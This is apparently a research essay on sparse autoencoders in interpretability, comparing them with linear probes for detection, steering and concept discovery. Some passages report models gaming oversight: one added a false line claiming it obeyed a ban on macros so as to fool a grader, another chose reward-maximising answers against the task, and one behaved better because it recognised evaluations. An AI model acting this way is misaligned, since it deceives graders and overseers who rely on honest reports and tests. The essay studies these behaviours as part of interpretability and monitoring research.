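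This is a strong result because it led people to a specific flaw they could see for themselves. Retraining the model without those examples would be the most direct confirmation. It is less clear how much the tool was needed. Someone who sees a model answer English prompts in Russian might well search the training data for English prompts with Russian answers, which takes only a simple script. The descriptions added the idea that the prompts were translations and that the model was responding to traces of the original language.

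The descriptions also contain false statements, for instance about quotations that don't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several tokens. A reader can check claims about a text against the text, but needs another method to check claims about what the model is planning. In the case of the rigged tool, the attribution graph provided an independent check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions suggested the earlier calculation and the graph confirmed it, while the *System Card* credits the graph with revealing that explanation.

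Such checks matter more when the suspected cause is a motive. During training, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, used a macro in a task that prohibited macros and added a line to its code saying it had not. The descriptions suggested that the line was meant to fool the grader. To test whether descriptions can capture this kind of reasoning, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a toy task that asked for an odd number, with a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, rebuilt the activation from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model with the difference between the two results. The model gave odd numbers more often, and steering with a random direction had less effect.

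Anthropic also used SAE features to look for faults in its training tasks. It chose concepts in advance, such as awareness of being tested, and monitored features for them on some of the training transcripts. In about one transcript in 1,000, features for test awareness were active for a genuine reason. In some of these transcripts, the model treated the task as broken or impossible. One such task involved a database that nobody had set up, and another asked for a proof of a false theorem. Linear probes could do the same monitoring, since the concepts were known. The transcripts also usually included explicit statements of suspicion, so a text search would probably have found many of the same tasks.

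## Whether the failures come from the method or from the task

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lost most comparisons on tasks where the concept was named in advance, and they did best at suggesting concepts that nobody had named. They may have lost because detection and steering don't suit SAEs, in which case even a perfect SAE might lose, and building better ones won't improve detection much. Another possible reason is that current SAEs represent a model's concepts badly. That defect should also harm discovery, where it is harder to notice because there are usually no known correct answers to check against.

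### The argument for a mismatch

Peng and colleagues separate tasks where a concept is the input from tasks where it is the output. They attribute the losses in detection to the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of activations, which leaves a detector that works from it with less information. In steering, they say, the SAE has to compete with prompting, which suits models trained to follow instructions. Many tools can be used once someone can name a concept, but few can produce a list of candidate concepts that is short enough to search and specific enough to be useful. Specificity matters in the rhyming couplet example because if the "rabbit" feature had been active for all animals, it would have been hard to tell whether the model had already planned its rhyme.

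The argument about information is sound, but it applies only to the best possible detectors. Any detector that reads the reconstruction could start from the raw activation and run the SAE first, so the best possible detector on raw activations is at least as good as the best possible one on reconstructions. In practice, researchers fit classifiers to a limited number of examples, and Kantamneni and colleagues had expected dictionary features to help most when examples are scarce or unreliable. A linear probe on dictionary features can also compute some things that a linear probe on activations can't, because the encoder sets weak features to zero. SAEs could therefore have done better in these comparisons, and experiments were needed to show that they mostly didn't.

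Lost information is also a problem for discovery. If the reconstruction leaves a concept out, the concept won't appear on any list of features.

Peng and colleagues have since softened their claim. The 2026 conference version, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), drops the words "Not to Act on Known Concepts" from the end of the original title. In the abstract, they now recommend SAEs for discovery "even if" SAEs may be less effective on known concepts, and they no longer write that the distinction between these uses "cleanly" separates good results from bad ones. Their wording on discovery is slightly stronger, with SAEs now described as "especially powerful" rather than "powerful".

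The softer version fits the evidence better. The original argument rested mainly on two large studies with negative results and two with positive results. All four were published before it, so it described a pattern rather than predicting one. Other studies contain exceptions on both sides. Rakuten was filtering for a known category, personal data, and SAE probes still beat probes on raw activations. In *AuditBench*, the investigator didn't know which behaviour to look for, yet the SAE barely helped.

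### The argument against the dictionaries

Smith and colleagues had started from the opposite expectation, that a dictionary of a model's real concepts should produce detectors that generalise well. When the experiment on harmful requests went the other way, they listed what could have gone wrong:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't help.
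- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form.
- The dictionary may lack some of the concepts, so a probe has to approximate them with other features.
- The dictionary may represent accidental patterns in the training data as well as it represents the real signal, which gives a probe no reason to prefer the real signal.

Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes. If SAEs distort or miss concepts, they need better training. If a concept like harmful intent isn't built from a few features, the method might have a more basic problem. People might also just define harmful intent vaguely, but then it is surprising that the linear probe generalised so well. Smith and colleagues are no longer sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of prompts.

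Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind report, argued about this with Marks on X, and Marks copied the exchange into the comments under the report. Nanda named three early hopes for SAEs: that they would find concepts nobody expected, represent concepts crisply, and decompose activations completely. Nanda still found the first promising, but it is a weaker claim on its own, and the team had set out to test the other two.

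Marks replied that the experiment didn't test those either. According to Marks, it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. They might not, so even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, a probe on a few of its features might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe.

Nanda answered that the size of the gap mattered. A small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor.

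Marks accepted known flaws, such as poor reconstruction, as evidence against SAEs in particular, but did not treat losses to simple baselines the same way. If an ordinary classifier already solves a task, Marks argued, the task has less need for any kind of interpretability. In this argument, a linear probe doesn't count as interpretability if someone uses it only as a classifier and doesn't study its direction.

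### Known concepts without labels

Marks also described a use of SAEs that doesn't fit the division into known and unknown concepts. Suppose all the doctors in a set of biographies are men and all the nurses are women. A classifier trained on them to recognise professions may learn gender instead. The researcher knows that gender is the problem but has no examples that separate it from profession, so a probe trained on this data couldn't tell the two apart. With an SAE, the researcher can read the feature labels and switch off the ones about gender.

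Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from cases like this, where people know what they want to oversee but lack data that isolates it, and only about 35% to come from finding problems nobody anticipated. Marks therefore considers it a fair test of SAEs to let people choose which features a probe may use, but not to limit the probe to a few features chosen by their statistics.

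There is still little evidence for this use. Marks and others tried it on biographies, but simply deleting gendered words also worked well. Kantamneni and colleagues ran an experiment close to the test Marks wants, in which a language model ranked features by their labels, but the ranking helped only slightly. Someone replying in the same thread doubted that the problem would come up often in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting data as they would into interpretability.

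By December 2025, Google DeepMind's practical advice was close to that of Peng and colleagues. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes SAEs as a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but recommends building a dataset once there is something clear to study. One of its examples is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The most effective direction came from a single contrasting pair of prompts, not from an SAE. A year earlier, the DeepMind team would have expected SAEs to make such an abstract concept easier to steer.

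### What each explanation predicts

If SAEs fail because the task doesn't suit them, fixing a flaw in a dictionary should hardly change how well it detects named concepts, and most flaws should do little harm to discovery. If they fail because the dictionaries are poor, SAEs should miss concepts even in artificial data where the true features are known, fixes should narrow the gap to linear probes, and omissions should hurt discovery. Both explanations can be partly right, since a dictionary can have serious flaws that aren't the reason it performs worse than other methods.

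### A useful signal that training drops

An SAE can lose a useful concept even when its training works exactly as intended. As a made-up example, suppose the first entry of an activation depends on the topic and is 8 for half of the texts and 0 for the rest. The second entry is 0.4 for texts with harmful intent and 0 for other texts. The SAE has one feature for each entry, and its loss is the squared error plus the total strength of the features, so $\lambda$ is 1. Leaving aside the constant offset, representing harmful intent with strength $z$ costs

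$$(0.4 - z)^2 + z$$

The loss is smallest at $z = 0$, where it equals 0.16. Representing the signal in full would give a loss of 0.4, so training switches the feature off. The topic feature stays on because leaving out an entry of 8 would give a loss of 64.

Losing the intent entry barely lowers the explained variance, the usual measure of reconstruction. The topic entry has a variance of 16, and if half of the texts are harmful, the intent entry has a variance of 0.04. An SAE that rebuilt the topic perfectly and filled in the average for intent would explain 99.75% of the variance. Yet a linear probe on the activations can reach an AUC of 1 by putting all its weight on the intent entry, while a probe on the reconstruction can do no better than chance. A $\lambda$ below 0.8 would have kept part of the signal. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but it drops a weak feature whenever $k$ or more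 stronger ones are active.

A similar loss may explain why a probe on SAE reconstructions did worse than the dense probe on disguised harmful requests. Google DeepMind also reports that larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones failed to reconstruct, so the reconstruction error isn't just noise. Studies of concept discovery rarely reveal such a loss because they mostly count the concepts a method finds rather than those it misses.

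### Missing features and random dictionaries

Researchers can count the features an SAE misses when the data is artificial. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations, each combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance.

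Some concepts occur far more often than others in real text. When Korznikov and colleagues built this variation into their data, all four dictionary designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. This supports the view that the dictionaries are at fault, as does *SynthSAEBench*, where ordinary probes beat SAEs at detecting features known to be present. The failure to recover rarer directions also counts against using dictionaries for discovery, since unexpected concepts are often rare.

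It is unclear how much of this applies to language models, because recovery depends heavily on the settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another artificial test in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 per example, but 23.4% when it kept 50.

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random versions, mainly on activations from Gemma-2-2B. They froze the decoder's directions at random values in one version and froze the encoder at random values in another. In a third, they trained the decoder but kept each direction close to its random starting point. If the standard tests measure whether a dictionary has learned a model's concepts, ordinary SAEs should easily beat all three.

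| Test | Normal SAE | Decoder near its random start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detection with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The top row comes from JumpReLU SAEs and the others from a variant of TopK, with slightly different numbers of active features.

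Results for decoders kept near their random start are less alarming than they look. The researchers required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction could still be 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times the direction of a real concept, which would give it a similarity of 0.6 with that concept. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activations, which have 2,304 entries, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. These decoders could therefore learn a lot, and their encoders could learn freely. With a fully random decoder, reconstruction and editing became clearly worse.

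The failure of single-feature detection is harder to attribute to the task. A dictionary of about 74,000 random directions did as well as a trained one, perhaps because some feature in such a large dictionary will match almost any concept by chance. Finding a feature that matches a named concept is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has captured how the model represents that concept.

The high label scores show that a feature can have a readable label without representing a concept that the model uses. For discovery, this matters most when researchers want to explain a model. It matters less in the study of headlines, where a feature only had to suggest a hypothesis, which the researchers then tested on new headlines. Repeating that study with a partly random dictionary would show how much of its success depends on what the SAE learned. Korznikov and colleagues present their work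 as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

### Absorbed, unstable and curved concepts

Some flaws, such as feature absorption, harm detection much more than discovery. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a more general one. Suppose the activation for a text about a rabbit combines an "animal" direction and a "rabbit" direction, at right angles and each with strength 1. Representing them with two separate features takes a total strength of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same activation with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, so its sparsity penalty is lower. The dictionary therefore learns a "rabbit" feature that also carries "animal", and an "animal" feature that is active for dogs and horses but not for rabbits.

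This feature misses every rabbit when used to detect animals, while a linear probe along the "animal" direction still catches them. A list of candidate concepts, however, would include both "animals" and "rabbits". Peng and colleagues' argument works well here, because a check on new texts would correct the feature's mistakes. The flaw is more serious when someone monitoring a model is reassured by an inactive "deception" feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is absent. The same is true when an SAE splits one concept among several features.

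Instability is a problem for discovery as well. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama-3-8B with different random starting points, and only about 30% of the features recurred from one run to another. A single dictionary is therefore more like a sample of possible concepts than a full list of what the model represents. A later study found that groups of features mostly cover the same parts of activation space from run to run, even though the individual features differ. So the information may be fairly stable, while the way an SAE divides it into features is partly arbitrary.

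An SAE's design also limits which concepts it can find, as Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions*. Models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while truth may need only one. A TopK SAE uses the same number of features for every activation, so it suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can vary that number, but each of their features switches on at a flat boundary. If three concepts lie along one direction at strengths 1, 2 and 3, no single boundary separates the middle one from the other two.

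Hindupur and colleagues tested these designs on artificial data and real activations. The designs missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions, and a new design built to handle both problems found some of them. But a linear probe also has a single flat boundary, so it can't isolate the middle concept either. Such concepts therefore can't explain why SAEs do worse than linear probes. They are more of a problem for discovery, where a researcher would have no reason to suspect that the list leaves out concepts of a certain shape.

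### A repair that barely changed probing

A November 2026 study comes close to a direct test of whether better dictionaries make better detectors. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined a quirk of many language models, which produce extremely large values in a few activation entries at a few tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance as a result. If an SAE rebuilds this direction almost perfectly, then

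$$\text{share missed elsewhere} \approx \frac{\text{share missed overall}}{1 - w}$$

where $w$ is the direction's share of the variance. With $w = 0.99$, an SAE that misses only 0.3% overall misses 30% of everything else. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of what lay outside the dominant direction.

The quirk also misleads researchers who look for important features by removing each one and measuring how much the model's predictions worsen. In the worst-affected models, about 47 of the 50 features that looked most important had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This happens because an SAE can rebuild the dominant direction from several features that each point partly elsewhere, as long as the other parts cancel out, and each run finds a different combination. When one of these features is removed,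 the other parts no longer cancel out, so the feature looks important even if it represents nothing in particular.

Delisle and Tan repaired this by removing the dominant direction, training the SAE on the rest, and then adding the direction back. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in other runs rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. The error outside the dominant direction also fell by up to a third. Automatic labels for the top features became more accurate on five of eight models, slightly more accurate on a sixth, and less accurate on the other two. In one model, the AUC rose from 0.551 to 0.732. Part of the improvement comes from different features ranking at the top.

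With 20 features per probe, the repair changed average accuracy over four text-classification tasks by less than one percentage point on every model. It helped people find stable, readable features but did almost nothing for detection, as we would expect if the failures came from the task. But this was only one repair, and it left other flaws in place. Across the whole dictionary, only 44% to 68% of features recurred between runs, about as many as before. The probing test also compared the repaired SAEs only with unrepaired ones, so it doesn't show how far either was from a probe on raw activations.

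Massive activations are unlikely to explain why sparse dictionaries did worse than other methods in the 2025 studies. Those studies mostly used Gemma 2 models, which were the least affected of the ten models, and the Gemma Scope dictionaries fail to reconstruct nearly the same share of the variance inside the dominant direction as outside it.

### Tests that can't rank similar dictionaries

Some benchmarks couldn't detect a better dictionary if researchers built one, which is another reason for caution. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026) examined six tests from SAEBench by rerunning them with different random seeds, following SAEs through training, and comparing scores with the truth on artificial data. Two tests failed badly. The first removes the features linked to one category and checks whether only that category's probe becomes less accurate. The second removes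 features linked to a misleading attribute, such as gender in the biographies, and checks whether a biased classifier improves. In some standard settings, scores on both tests fell during training, so a barely trained SAE scored higher than a finished one. The second test is based on the use of SAEs that Marks considers most promising, so that use lacks a reliable benchmark.

The most reliable of the six was the probing test built on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. For probes on one feature, a difference of 0.004 in accuracy exceeds the noise from rerunning the test. On SAEBench's smaller default test, the threshold is 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues used this default test, and the difference in their main comparison, 0.72 for normal SAEs against 0.69 for partly random ones, is below that threshold. A single comparison on this test could therefore miss a real but modest advantage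 of normal SAEs.

Variants of the same SAE design were hard to tell apart even with the 113 datasets. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished such variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. Different scores ranked very different SAEs in broadly similar orders (average rank correlation 0.44), but their rankings of similar SAEs were almost unrelated (0.08), so a researcher could nearly always find some score on which a new variant comes first. Small improvements in probing may therefore have gone unnoticed, which weakens the evidence that newer designs don't improve it. But noise of this size can't account for the larger gaps between SAEs and simpler methods.

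### Four causes that look alike

A low SAE score can have several causes, and studies often change more than one thing at a time. Three of the causes below make SAEs look bad, while a weak baseline makes them look good.

| Cause | How to test for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost information | Train the same probe on activations and on reconstructions | The AUC for new harmful requests was 0.048 lower on reconstructions |
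| Wrong feature chosen | Keep the dictionary and change only the way of choosing features | Filtering by effect on the output raised steering scores |
| Poor label | Compare the label with the texts that activate the feature | A good detector of places in Italy had a label about researchers' names |
| Weak baseline | Give the simpler method the same tokens, examples and tuning | With a fairer baseline, SAE probes won 8.7% of comparisons instead of 19.6% |

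A poor label and a wrong choice of feature are easy to confuse. In *AxBench*, the SAE detected concepts much better when features were chosen using labelled examples rather than the features' own labels, which fits both explanations. To tell them apart, a researcher could write a more accurate label for the original feature and score the feature on the concept in the new label. If it does well, the old label was wrong. If the old label was accurate and another feature detects the concept better, the problem was the choice of feature.

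Changing one thing at a time shows how much each cause contributes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a feature chosen by its label has an AUC of 0.70, a feature chosen with labelled examples has 0.90, a probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction has 0.93, and a probe on raw activations has 0.95. Of the 0.25 gap, choosing the feature by its label accounts for 0.20, using only one feature accounts for 0.03, and information lost in the reconstruction accounts for 0.02. A better SAE could recover that 0.02 and perhaps some of the rest.

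If a gap remains after addressing all four causes, the model may have no separate feature for the named concept, which is the first explanation on Smith and colleagues' list. Even then, the concept may be a simple combination of features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* gives the example of the letter L, which a model might represent with one feature for the capital and another for the lowercase letter. A probe on both features would detect the letter, and neither feature would be faulty.

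### The crossed experiment

Lamsiyah and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate some of these causes within one study. It combines every option for three choices:

1. The dictionary, such as SAEs of different designs.
2. The rule for selecting features, with or without labelled examples. Every dictionary uses the same rules.
3. For steering, the controller, which either makes the same edit every time or decides from the input whether to edit.

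All combinations would use the same training, validation and test data. The baselines would be probes on raw activations for detection and directions computed from raw activations for steering. They would get the same labels and amount of tuning. For steering, the researchers would report how much of the desired change each combination achieves at each level of damage to the model's other abilities, so that no method scores best just because its strength setting happens to suit the test.

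Two dictionaries, two selection rules and two controllers give eight combinations, and comparing their scores is more informative than looking at any one alone. For example, if dictionary B beats dictionary A when researchers select features by label, but the two score the same when researchers select features using labelled examples, then B probably has better labels but not better features. Published comparisons seldom allow such conclusions because they often vary something else too, as *CLaS-Bench* does with the layer.

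Adding one of Korznikov and colleagues' random dictionaries to the proposal would show how much of a score comes from having many features to choose from. Adding a probe on the full reconstruction would directly measure how much information the reconstruction loses.

The experiment only covers concepts chosen in advance, so it can't show whether SAEs are as good at discovery as Peng and colleagues believe. Testing this would require texts with a known set of planted concepts, some of them rare. Researchers could then count how many of these concepts each method missed, comparing at least three methods: a trained dictionary, a partly random dictionary, and a strong language model that reads the texts directly.
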